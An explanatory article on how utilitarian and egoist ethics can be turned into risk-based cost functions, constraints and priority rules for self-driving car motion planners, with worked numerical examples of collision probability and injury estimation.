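# Turning utilitarian and egoist ethics into decision rules for self-driving cars, and putting values on people and property

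## What the two theories ask, and how a self-driving car chooses its path

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake in place of a human driver. The software repeatedly chooses a path during a journey, and every path carries some chance of hurting somebody, such as a passenger, another driver, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Philosophers and engineers have tried to base that choice on moral theories, including utilitarianism and egoism. Both theories judge an act by its consequences, but they disagree about whose interests count.

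Engineers call the car making the decision the "ego vehicle", though the term doesn't imply egoism. Here, "road user" means anyone in traffic, inside or outside a vehicle, whom that car's choice can affect.

### Utilitarianism and egoism

Utilitarianism holds that the best act is the one that produces the most total well-being. The textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* builds the theory from four claims. First, only the outcome of an act matters morally. Second, the value of an outcome depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it. Third, a given amount of well-being counts the same whoever enjoys it. Fourth, amounts of well-being add up, so helping five people by a given amount each is five times as good as helping one person by that amount. A self-driving car's decision rule can apply the last two claims almost literally by counting each person's harm equally and adding up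 the harms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* warns that the slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is a poor guide to utilitarianism. An act can benefit most people and still fail the utilitarian test if the few who lose by it lose much more than the many gain. A utilitarian car would therefore minimise total harm rather than the number of people it hits, and ten bruises may well be less harm than one death.

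Nobody knows the outcome of a manoeuvre beforehand, so a usable version of the theory has to rank acts by their expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, then summed. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives (100 expected lives) therefore beats a 50% chance of saving 150 (75 expected lives). *Types of Utilitarianism* also describes a doctor who treats a chronic runny nose with a drug that cures one patient in a hundred and kills the rest. The patient happens to recover, which is the best possible result, but the decision is still reckless. Dangerous overtaking is likewise a bad decision even when nobody gets hurt.

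Ethical egoism is the view that each agent morally ought to do whatever best serves its own interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes it from psychological egoism, the empirical claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. Some behavior is hard to reconcile with that claim, such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save others. How selfish people actually are does not determine whether ethical egoism is correct.

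The distinction matters because much of the writing about selfish cars concerns what buyers want. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey by Bonnefon and colleagues in which most participants judged utilitarian cars the most moral but tended to prefer riding in a car that would protect them at all costs. That finding gives manufacturers a motive to build egoist cars, but it is not an argument that they should.

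Nor does an egoist have to be ruthless. People who break promises whenever it suits them soon find that nobody accepts their promises, and so an egoist often does best by acting as if others mattered. But this argument reaches only as far as other people's power to cooperate or retaliate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. It gives an egoist no reason to rescue a drowning stranger who can do nothing in return. A pedestrian who meets a particular car once, for two seconds, is in much the same position, unless the law or the car maker's reputation supplies the retaliation. (A car has no welfare of its own, and the usual assumption is that an egoist car serves its passengers.)

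### The planner's cycle

Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, divide a self-driving car's software into perception, decision-making and control. Decision-making has several levels. Mission planning picks the route, behavioural planning chooses a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and motion planning works out the movements needed to perform it. The moral theories apply mostly to motion planning. The software that does motion planning is called the planner, and it works with trajectories. A trajectory is a planned path together with the speed at each point.

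*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner with open code, which this section uses as its example. One round, starting with the sensing and prediction that come before planning, goes as follows.

1. Cameras, radar and laser scanners supply data, from which the perception software estimates what is around the car and where.
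2. A neural network predicts where the other road users will go. For each of them it gives a most likely path, with a two-dimensional bell curve around it to express the uncertainty.
3. The planner generates a large set of possible trajectories for the ego vehicle and works out what each would mean for every road user.
4. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and keeps only those in the highest level that has any. One of the tests is a ceiling on risk. A trajectory above the ceiling stays out unless nothing better exists.
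5. A cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory one number, scores those that remain. In normal driving the number combines risk, progress towards the destination and comfort. When no trajectory is fully valid, risk alone counts.
6. The car drives the trajectory with the lowest cost for a single time step, and the planner starts again from the new position.

A moral theory can enter this cycle at step 4, as a condition that a trajectory must meet, or at step 5, as part of the score. Because the cycle repeats, the planner can abandon any manoeuvre partway through. For example, it can stop overtaking half a second in if the cyclist wobbles.

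### Risk

Driving at any real speed is never completely safe. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, gives the reason in terms of stopping times: at 100 km/h a passenger car needs three seconds to come to rest and a loaded tractor-trailer eight, and no one can predict surrounding traffic accurately over such a stretch. The planner therefore needs a quantity that covers both how likely a crash is and how bad it would be. Geisslinger and his co-authors use the standard one,

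R = p × H,

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm, an estimate of how badly the person would be hurt if that collision happened, on a scale from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (the worst possible). Suppose that a trajectory gives a pedestrian a 1% chance of a collision with harm 0.4. Her risk is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. A 0.4% chance of a collision with harm 1 comes to 0.004 as well, although many people would not regard the two prospects as equivalent. Geisslinger and colleagues make a similar observation in the 2022 paper, and it is one of their reasons for adding a separate term for the worst harm.

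The probability has several sources. Sensors are noisy, have limited range and can be blocked by a parked van. Perception software may misclassify an object or misjudge its position, and other people may act unexpectedly. The 2022 planner models only uncertainty about other people's actions, so its probabilities leave out the danger from sensor limits and perception errors.

Computing R raises two problems. First, a trajectory lasts several seconds, and the chance of hitting the same cyclist at one moment is not independent of the chance a moment later, so adding up the risk at each moment would count the same danger repeatedly. The 2022 planner instead uses the highest value of p × H along the trajectory. Second, the ego vehicle can estimate the danger to itself from everyone around it, but for anyone else it can estimate only the danger of a collision with itself. This makes the ego vehicle's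 risk look too large by comparison. In 2021, Geisslinger and colleagues suggested dividing that risk by the number of potential collisions considered, but left a proper solution to later work.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) says that motion planning commonly understands risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle itself, given limited knowledge of its surroundings. A planner that minimises this risk already follows something close to egoism, whether or not its designers had a moral theory in mind. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users.

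### Overtaking a cyclist

Such choices also arise in ordinary driving. For example, a self-driving car (the ego vehicle) may come up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car approaches from the opposite direction. In this example, the ego vehicle carries one passenger and the other car carries only its driver. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

If the ego vehicle squeezes past within its own lane, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking the cyclist, with harm 0.6 to him and 0.01 to the passenger. If it crosses the centre line to leave a wide gap, the chance of striking him falls to 1 in 10,000, but there is now a 4 in 10,000 chance of a head-on collision, with harm 0.5 to the passenger and 0.5 to the oncoming driver. In millionths, the risks are:

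| Road user | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 600 | 60 |
| Passenger | 10 | 201 |
| Oncoming driver | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 610 | 461 |

A utilitarian rule, which minimises total risk, selects the wide gap. An egoist rule, which minimises risk to the car's own passengers, selects the narrow one. Most likely nobody will be hurt either way, but shifting a metre sideways moves risk from one person to another, and over millions of such manoeuvres some of that risk will turn into injuries. A small change in the estimates can also reverse the utilitarian choice. If the chance of a head-on collision is 6 in 10,000 instead of 4, the wide gap's total risk becomes 661 and the utilitarian rule selects the narrow gap.

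Staying behind the cyclist would be less risky than either option. In an illustration from the 2022 paper, the car waits because overtaking would exceed the ceiling. But on many roads, a planner designed only to minimize risk would hardly move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The planner must also give some weight to reaching the destination, and that requires a judgement about how much danger a shorter journey is worth.

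Goodall notes that human drivers make the same sort of choice when they cross the lane line to give a cyclist room. But in a self-driving car, somebody writes the policy beforehand. A 2014 Google patent described how a car might position itself within its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk.

There is some evidence that the choice of policy makes a difference beyond a worked example. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one that minimised only the ego vehicle's risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to the ego vehicle were about the same under both planners, but those to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower under Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. The advantage for pedestrians and cyclists was less clear in the harm from simulated accidents, which the researchers attribute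 partly to the small number of accidents. Their planner combines total risk with other principles, so the comparison does not test utilitarianism alone. The simulated traffic also did not react to the ego vehicle.

### From trolleys to risk

The public debate began with crashes and took as its model the trolley problem, a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people on the track unless a bystander diverts it onto a siding, where it will kill one. Basl and Behrends give a version for cars in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*. A group of pedestrians runs into the street, and the car can miss them only by turning and killing a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The people Basl and Behrends call trolley optimists want to settle what is right in such cases and program cars to do it.

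Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, reports Patrick Lin's defence of trolley cases. Lin thinks they isolate questions that real traffic blurs, such as whether the number of lives at stake matters and whether killing is worse than letting die. He adds that programmers, unlike a driver in a panic, have time to get the answer right.

The main objection is that driving differs from the trolley problem, where the deaths are certain and there is a single choice between two options. A car has a continuous range of possible trajectories and must rely on probabilities. Roff expects self-driving cars to use partially observed Markov decision processes, which model an agent that takes a series of actions without full knowledge of its surroundings, choosing each one with later states in mind. Such a process has no single decision to which the trolley verdict could apply. A learning system would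 also need hundreds or thousands of training runs on trolley-like crashes, and someone would first have to specify which result was correct. This last point seems right, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that a cost function will supply its own values.

Uncertainty alone does not invalidate the thought experiments. As Basl and Behrends reply, one can imagine a switch that has an 80 percent chance of diverting the trolley. They object to the thought experiments on other grounds. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about how much of the training data should be unavoidable crashes. Training heavily on these rare crashes might make the car worse at ordinary driving, and so cause more deaths. The programmers might then be right to choose a design that, in some very unusual case, hits five people instead of one. Their principle applies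 to the design as a whole and need not determine every manoeuvre. Utilitarians have long drawn a similar distinction between the standard that makes an act right and the procedure people should use to decide how to act.

Still, the question behind the trolley problem applies to self-driving cars, because a car's choice of path determines who is more likely to become a victim. Geisslinger and colleagues apply the risk formula to the trolley case. With every probability and harm set to 1, the total risk is 1 on one path and 5 on the other, so a utilitarian rule takes the path with one victim. An egoist rule cannot choose, since the people in the car are safe on both paths. If the five would instead survive with injuries of 0.2 each, both totals are 1, and the utilitarian rule cannot choose between one death and five injuries. Whether that result is sensible depends on whether 0.2 is the right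 value for each injury.

The change from deaths to risks also matters legally. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims. But it saw no violation of human dignity in minimising the number of victims if this is based on probabilities and nobody yet knows who the victims would be.

Anyone who wants to build or judge such a rule has to make several decisions in order, because each relies on those before it. The first is what the software will measure, and whether a given concern belongs in the score or in a condition that no score can override. The next is how to estimate harm, which is one of the two factors in the formula for risk. Then somebody has to set values for people, property and animals, because neither the utilitarian nor the egoist rule can be written out in full without them. The last steps are to decide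 who may set the balance between passengers and everyone else, and to test whether the finished code does what the theory requires.

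## Turning a moral principle into something a car can measure

Moral principles are about harm, duty and fairness, while a planner works with positions, speeds, types of object and probabilities. Converting one into the other takes six steps:

1. State what, on the principle, makes one act better than another.
2. List the facts that this makes relevant.
3. Strike out the facts that the car cannot sense.
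4. Give each remaining fact a measurable stand-in.
5. Choose the form in which each stand-in enters the planner: a cost, a constraint or a strict priority.
6. Settle which concern takes precedence when two conflict.

The steps usually take more than one pass, because an engineer who finds no workable stand-in at step 4 has to go back and ask whether some other fact would do. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues use an explicitly iterative method to get from human values to engineering specifications. They tested their first version, a speed controller for a pedestrian crosswalk with an obstructed view, on a real car on a closed course.

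### Choosing a reading of the principle

Two engineers can follow the principle "harm the fewest people" as worded and select different manoeuvres. Suppose manoeuvre X gives each of two people a 10% chance of serious injury, and manoeuvre Y gives one person a 60% chance. One engineer counts the people exposed to risk and selects Y. The other counts expected injuries and selects X, which has 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 expected injuries, compared with 0.6 for Y.

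Expected injuries seems the better reading, because over a thousand such choices, X would injure about 200 people and Y about 600. Counting exposed people also treats a 60% chance of injury like a 1% chance, and almost every trajectory exposes everyone nearby to some risk. The engineer would therefore have to add a threshold, and the car's choice would depend on where it was set. If only people with a risk above 5% count, the car would still choose Y, but at a threshold of 20% it would choose X, because X would then expose nobody.

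Even on this reading, a broken wrist and a death each count as one person harmed. A utilitarian would follow a different principle and add up the severity of the harms.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that a survey of drivers could not settle how to read the principle, because inferring what is right solely from what people do or believe commits the naturalistic fallacy. On their account, ethics supplies a condition that an act must meet, and observation shows whether the act meets it. They give the example of a driver who pulls into a busy main road without waiting for a gap. In some places other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere nobody expects it, and waiting has the higher expected utility. The principle is the same in both places, and local custom matters because it affects what will happen. Step 1 therefore needs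 a moral argument, and observation becomes useful from step 2 onwards.

### What the car can sense

To apply the rule "harm the fewest people", a car needs facts such as how many people each trajectory could hit, how likely each collision is and whether it would seriously injure them. Some of these are hard to obtain, since the car may be unable to tell, for example, how many people are in an oncoming van. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that software for recognising pedestrians and cyclists makes mistakes and may not report a person's posture or orientation. They think highly detailed calculations of a crash's outcome have questionable value when the car is unsure what an object is.

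They propose writing the rules in terms of collisions instead of harm. They borrow the structure of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which each law gives way to those above it. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding that would break the first rule. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding that would break either rule above. To follow these rules, the software only has to classify objects.

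A duty not to start a collision is easier to measure than a duty to prevent harm, but it is also weaker. The car never has to put itself in the way of somebody else's crash, and if it swerves and leaves two other cars unable to avoid each other, it still hasn't collided with anything itself. Gerdes and Thornton mention this possibility and suggest addressing it with communication between vehicles and suitable constraints. They also accept that their ranking will sometimes do worse by a consequentialist calculation, because a minor injury to a pedestrian could do less harm to society than serious property damage.

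*Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (Goodall, 2016) describes a case that is harder to accept, in which a car is programmed to avoid pedestrians at all costs. Someone appears in front of it in a two-lane tunnel, and because it cannot stop, it swerves into the path of a bus full of passengers. The three rules above would give the same result, since they treat the bus as one vehicle however many people are on board. If the car can't count the passengers, using the average number for a bus would be better than ignoring them.

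### Choosing stand-ins

A stand-in should rise and fall with the fact it replaces, but other factors could change it too. Goodall imagines software that adjusts the space a car leaves around pedestrians in each district, using settlements from past crash lawsuits. If injured people in poor districts settled for less because they were poor, the car would pass closer to pedestrians there, and the programmers would have unintentionally raised the risk to poor people.

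A stand-in can also fail because its formula gives the wrong sign in some situations. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner from TORC Robotics. At traffic lights, the planner calculates a penalty by multiplying the car's speed above a stopping speed by 1 − d/R, where d is the distance to the stopping point and R is the distance at which the rule starts to apply. This factor grows as the car gets closer. Beyond R, however, it is negative, so the formula would reward the car for accelerating towards the light. The planner therefore sets the factor to zero at those distances.

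Some concerns may get no stand-in. Hajieghrary and colleagues judged their planner's driving against a separate set of 25 rules. Twelve of these, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, had no term of their own in the planner. The planner still scored well on some of the twelve, partly because the test scenarios rarely included a stop sign or an occupied crosswalk.

### Three forms

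Suppose that a stopped van blocks the lane and the planner has three trajectories to choose from. These numbers are invented.

| Trajectory | Total risk (millionths) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to move | 40 | 60 |
| Pass slowly | 41 | 5 |
| Pass at once | 300 | 0 |

A weighted cost multiplies each concern by a number and adds the results. For a trajectory T,

J(T) = w₁c₁(T) + w₂c₂(T) + … + wₙcₙ(T),

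where each c measures one concern, each w is its weight, and the planner selects the lowest J. If a second of delay counts as much as 2 millionths of risk, the three costs are 160, 51 and 300, and the car passes slowly. If a second counts as much as 60 millionths, the costs are 3,640, 341 and 300, and the car passes at once. Any price between about 0.02 and 52 millionths per second selects the slow pass, so in this case the weight doesn't have to be precise.

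A constraint sets a limit on one concern and lets the others decide among the trajectories that respect it:

minimise J(T), subject to r(T) ≤ L,

where r is the risk and L the limit. With a limit of 100 millionths and J measuring only delay, the car passes slowly. With a limit of 500 it passes at once, and with a limit of 30 no trajectory qualifies.

Strict priority puts the concerns in order and consults a lower one only to break a tie. Engineers call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words in the same way, letter by letter. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) gives the usual definition: trajectory T beats trajectory T′ if there is some concern i for which

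cᵢ(T) < cᵢ(T′), and cⱼ(T) = cⱼ(T′) for every j < i.

To apply a strict ranking of concerns, a planner can find the lowest achievable value of the first concern, hold that value fixed while it minimises the second, and so on down the list. Each level requires another round of optimisation, which is a lot of computation for a car that replans many times a second. With risk ranked above delay, the car in the example waits a full minute to avoid one extra millionth of risk.

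### Costs for consequences, constraints for duties

Gerdes and Thornton compare minimising a cost function to consequentialism, the family of theories which includes utilitarianism and judges acts by their outcomes. They compare a constraint to a rule in deontological ethics, which holds that people have duties they must respect even when breaking them would bring a better result.

They give two reasons for using a constraint rather than an enormous weight. When one cost is many orders of magnitude larger than the others, the calculation can become numerically unstable and produce rapidly changing or extreme commands. A single sum can also obscure which goals matter most. Stating that the car must avoid pedestrians however abruptly it has to steer is clearer than giving a collision a million times the cost of a turn of the wheel.

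Gerdes and Thornton prefer to treat traffic laws as costs rather than hard constraints. Human drivers already weigh the law against other aims when they roll through stop signs, slightly exceed the speed limit or cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked car. In Gerdes and Thornton's simulations of a blocked lane, a car that treats the lane boundaries as hard constraints stops behind the obstacle and adds to the blockage for everyone behind it. If crossing the boundaries carries a cost instead, the car can pass on the left where passing is legal and nothing is coming, or use the shoulder if that is safer.

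If Kim and colleagues are right, the fact that people bend traffic laws cannot show that cars may do so. Gerdes and Thornton give another reason to let cars bend the law, which is that cars that follow it rigidly could slow traffic and lose public acceptance. That is a claim about consequences, and anyone who adopts their scheme has to be willing to defend it as one. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a Stanford researcher's view that the existing social contract around driving should apply to automated vehicles. That view, too, needs an argument that the existing contract is a good one.

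*Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) applies the approach to model predictive control, a method that replans after every short step. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports experiments with a car driving around an obstruction on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. Thornton uses virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do, to help choose how much weight to give to following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying the law. Gerdes and Thornton had suggested, for example, that an automated taxi might give more weight to passenger comfort, and an automated ambulance might keep farther from pedestrians.

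The match between forms and theories is useful but approximate. A utilitarian may adopt a constraint because it gives better results than case-by-case calculation. A constraint against collisions also has to allow some risk, because no trajectory is perfectly safe. Goodall asks how confident a car must be that the other lane is clear before it crosses a double yellow line. At 98% confidence it would be wrong about once in 50 crossings, and at 99.99% about once in 10,000. He adds that the threshold might depend on whether the car is avoiding a plastic bag or a fallen pedestrian. If the threshold varies with the stakes, the planner is weighing consequences even though it uses a constraint.

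### When every trajectory breaks a constraint

Sometimes no available trajectory meets all the constraints, and the car still has to do something. The common solution is to soften them. The planner may exceed a limit by some amount s, called the slack, but pays a penalty for it:

minimise J(T) + ρs, subject to r(T) ≤ L + s and s ≥ 0.

The larger the penalty ρ, the more weight the planner gives to staying within the limit. Giving each constraint its own penalty produces a hierarchy of constraints. Gerdes and Thornton describe the result as a hybrid, in which the car follows its rules until they conflict and then uses the penalties to resolve the conflict in a consequentialist way. So the car's ethics in a dilemma depend mostly on the penalties.

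The choice of penalty can bring back the two readings of "harm the fewest people". Suppose the constraint limits each person's chance of serious injury to 5%. X exceeds the limit by 5 percentage points for each of two people, and Y exceeds it by 55 points for one person. If the penalty equals the total excess, it is 10 for X and 55 for Y, so the planner selects X. If every breach carries the same penalty, the planner selects Y, because Y has one breach and X has two.

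Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner has four tiers of soft constraints, with safety at the top, followed by traffic rules, comfort and efficiency. The penalty weights range from 100 million to 1. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints, so even collision avoidance is soft. The researchers say that a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a safety violation.

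They also square the slack, so small violations add very little penalty. With those weights, a shortfall of 0.001 in the safety tier adds the same penalty as a shortfall of 10 in the efficiency tier. A penalty proportional to the slack, if large enough, would keep the constraints exactly whenever that is possible, but the researchers found that squaring made the calculation more reliable. In simulation, the planner relaxed its collision constraint on about 2.5% of time steps, meaning that it came closer to another road user than its safety distance allowed, not necessarily that it hit anyone.

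Another simplification is that all the constraints in a tier share one slack variable at each moment, so only the worst violation is penalized. Driving too close to two pedestrians at once therefore carries the same penalty as driving equally close to one. That may be acceptable in a research prototype, which also records how far it relaxed each rule so that engineers can check. But it would be a serious flaw in a planner meant to harm the fewest people.

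### Testing weights and strict priority

A weighted cost permits any harm if the benefit is large enough. At 2 millionths of risk per second, the planner in the van example would accept a certain death (harm 1, or a million millionths) to save 500,000 seconds, which is nearly six days. No single manoeuvre saves that much time, but a fleet that takes 2 millionths of extra risk to save one second, 500,000 times over, can expect to cause harm equal to one death. Driving requires some trade between risk and time. The particular danger of a weight is that somebody may choose it because the car drives smoothly, without working out how much saved time it treats as equal to a life.

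Weights also have technical problems. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, observe that suitable weights vary greatly between scenarios and are easy to misinterpret. A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. Suppose three trajectories score (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two concerns, where lower is better. The middle one loses under any positive weights, because one of the extremes always has a lower total.

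Strict priority rules out such trades. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) treats avoiding a collision as incomparably more important than obeying lane-change rules, and most people would probably agree. According to *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), Wang and colleagues' 2020 planner applies a strict order to people, ranking road users and reducing the risk of collision in descending order of rank. Taken literally, such an order lets a tiny reduction in risk for someone near the top outweigh any increase for someone lower down.

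Halder and colleagues illustrate the weakness of strict priority with two pairs of costs. A trajectory with costs of 3.005 and 100 beats one with costs of 3.006 and 2. The difference of 0.001 in the higher-priority cost is probably much smaller than the error in the estimate, yet it makes the lower-priority cost irrelevant.

Their remedy is to sort each cost into bands and treat all values in a band as equal. The bands can differ in width. Driving 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h over the speed limit might count as the same, while 10 km/h over would fall into a worse band. In the van example, with bands 50 millionths wide, waiting and passing slowly fall into the same band, so the car compares their delays and passes slowly.

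Bands reduce the problem without removing it. Risks of 50 and 51 would fall on different sides of a boundary, so the extra millionth would again decide the choice, whatever the delay. Risks of 1 and 50 would count as equal, so the planner would accept the higher one to save a second. Replacing the bands with a rule that ignores any difference in risk of less than 5 can make the comparisons circular. Take three trajectories with risks of 40, 44 and 48 and delays of 10, 5 and 0 seconds. The second beats the first on delay, the third beats the second on delay, and the first beats the third on risk.

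The number of bands also matters. In an example with a broken-down vehicle, Halder and colleagues rank avoiding a collision above making progress, and progress above staying in lane. They use six bands of violation for progress and three for the lane, but only one for collisions, so the planner treats a scrape and a fatal crash as equally bad. If every trajectory led to a collision, it would choose between them by how much progress they made.

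If each concern has a limited number of bands, a planner can express strict priority as a single cost. In the broken-down vehicle example, weights of 32 for collision, 4 for progress and 1 for lane keeping would work, because the two lower concerns can add at most 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, which is less than 32. Without bands, no single number can represent the order in general.

### Settling precedence

A planner can combine all three forms, and step 6 determines how they fit together. Kim and colleagues' scheme applies the constraints first. Everybody must be able to act on the same reasons without defeating the act's purpose, and the act must respect other people's autonomy, which means not interfering with their ethical plans without their consent. The agent then looks for the greatest expected utility among the acts that pass both tests.

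They apply this to a pedestrian who runs in front of a fast car while another car follows close behind. Failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, which is incompatible with whatever the pedestrian was planning to do. Braking might cause a rear-end crash, but the driver can rationally believe that it might not. Only braking passes the autonomy test, so the car brakes without calculating utility.

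That is probably the right decision in this case. But the test depends only on whether the following driver could escape unhurt, not on how likely that is. The result would be the same if a rear-end crash were 99% likely and the following vehicle were a crowded minibus. To make the probability of that crash matter, an engineer has to add a risk limit to the constraint or account for the crash in the cost function instead.

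## Estimating how badly each person would be hurt

The risk formula needs a collision probability and a harm value for every road user on each trajectory. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate both from things a car can sense or estimate, such as position, speed, mass and type of road user. Geisslinger explains the method more fully and openly discusses its weaknesses in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

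### Collision probability

The planner looks two seconds ahead. For every tenth of a second, its neural network supplies a bell curve for each other road user's position, with a mean, a spread in each direction and a correlation between the two. The planner puts the outline of the ego vehicle where the trajectory would take it at that moment, and works out how much of the bell curve falls inside:

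p ≈ ∫∫ f(x, y) dx dy,

where f is the probability density of the other road user's position and the integral covers the area of the ego vehicle. A single bell curve would treat a long van as a point, so the planner combines three, for the centre, front and rear.

The collision probability depends heavily on the spread of the predicted position. Suppose the ego vehicle draws level with a cyclist whose predicted position is 1.5 m from its side. If the sideways spread (one standard deviation) is 0.5 m, the cyclist has to be at least three standard deviations closer than predicted for a collision, and the probability is about 0.13%. If the spread is 0.75 m, two standard deviations are enough, and the probability is about 2.3%, which is about 17 times as high.

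Geisslinger notes that the bell curves extend past the edge of the road. Some of the probability therefore falls where a vehicle could not be, and the collision probability comes out too low. For a road user whose predicted position is one standard deviation from the edge, about 16% of the curve lies beyond it. The error is probably worst for people who travel close to the edge, many of whom are cyclists.

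*Learning to Drive Ethically* uses a faster method with a more serious flaw. Its software first checks whether the ego vehicle's rectangle would overlap the other road user's rectangle if the prediction were exactly right. If not, it sets the collision probability to zero. If so, the probability is e^(−D²/2), where D is the distance between the ego vehicle and the predicted position, measured in standard deviations. In the example above, the two rectangles never touch, so the probability is zero whether the spread is 0.5 m or 0.75 m. The check saves computation, but it lets a car pass very close to a cyclist without adding anything to its estimated risk.

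Predictions of pedestrians' movements may also be good on average but poor where errors are dangerous. Researchers mostly judge pedestrian predictors by the average distance between predicted and actual positions, according to *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026). That average counts a half-metre error along the pavement the same as a half-metre error towards the traffic. The predictor in the 2026 study also uses information about crossing zones and recent values of time-to-collision, which is the time left before impact if both parties keep moving as they are.

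### From change of speed to injury

The harm estimate starts from the change of speed that a collision would cause, which crash researchers write as Δv. For road user A in a collision with road user B,

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other. The fraction follows from the conservation of momentum, on the simplifying assumption that the two move together after the impact. The lighter party therefore undergoes the larger change. If a 1,500 kg car and a 15,000 kg truck meet head-on at 10 m/s each, the car's speed changes by about 18 m/s and the truck's by about 2 m/s.

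The angle is essential. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, also lists a simpler formula that subtracts one speed from the other and ignores direction. For two cars that collide head-on at the same speed, this formula gives a change of zero.

Geisslinger and colleagues convert Δv into harm with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1:

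H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

Here c₀ sets where the curve starts to rise, c₁ sets how steeply it rises, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. The researchers fitted these coefficients to data from the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government database of police-reported crashes.

H is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades injuries from 1 (minor) upwards, and a person's MAIS, or maximum score, is the grade of their worst injury. MAIS3+ means that this grade is at least 3, which counts as serious. A broken thigh bone is a typical example. If H = 0.24, 24 in 100 people in such a collision would suffer a serious injury or worse. Geisslinger uses this probability as the measure of harm on the assumption that it rises with the severity of the crash.

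The researchers fitted separate models for protected road users, such as people in cars and trucks, and unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists. For the same change in speed, harm is higher for unprotected users. Harm to protected users also depends on whether the impact is to the front, side or rear.

### A car hits a pedestrian

If a 1,500 kg car strikes a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500/1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 m/s, and the car's by 75/1,575 × 10, or about 0.5 m/s.

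The paper does not give the fitted coefficients, so the harm values here are calculated from invented ones. These are c₀ = 4 and c₁ = 0.3 for unprotected road users, and c₀ = 5.5, c₁ = 0.25 and c_area = 0 for protected road users.

| | Pedestrian | Passenger in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Change of speed | 9.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Harm | 0.24 | 0.005 |
| Risk if the collision has a 1% probability | 0.0024 | 0.00005 |

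At 5 m/s, the pedestrian's harm would be 0.07, so halving the speed removes more than two-thirds of it.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticises an earlier planner, evidently the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, for ignoring the fact that a collision can be much worse for one party than for the other. As far as harm is concerned, the criticism is mistaken, because the formulas give the two parties different changes of speed and, in this case, different curves. (The paper also objects that the planner ignores how uncertain other road users are about the car's movements, and that objection holds.)

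The passenger's figure has a different problem. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it gives some harm even when Δv is zero. Geisslinger considers this unimportant, arguing that Δv is zero only if both parties are standing still. But Δv is also close to zero for any car that hits a pedestrian. With the invented coefficients, harm at Δv = 0 is 0.0041, nearly 90% of the passenger's 0.0046. Almost all the weight an egoist rule gives to avoiding the pedestrian would therefore come from an error in the curve.

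### From many moments to one value

These formulas give each road user a separate risk for every moment of a trajectory, of which the planner keeps only the highest:

R(u) = max over t of p(u, t) × H(u, t),

where u is the trajectory and t is time. Suppose the car drives beside a pedestrian for two seconds, with a 1% collision probability and a harm of 0.24 at each of 20 moments. Adding the risks gives 0.048, while the maximum is 0.0024. If the prediction is a metre out at one moment, it will probably be about a metre out a tenth of a second later, so the lower figure should be nearer the truth.

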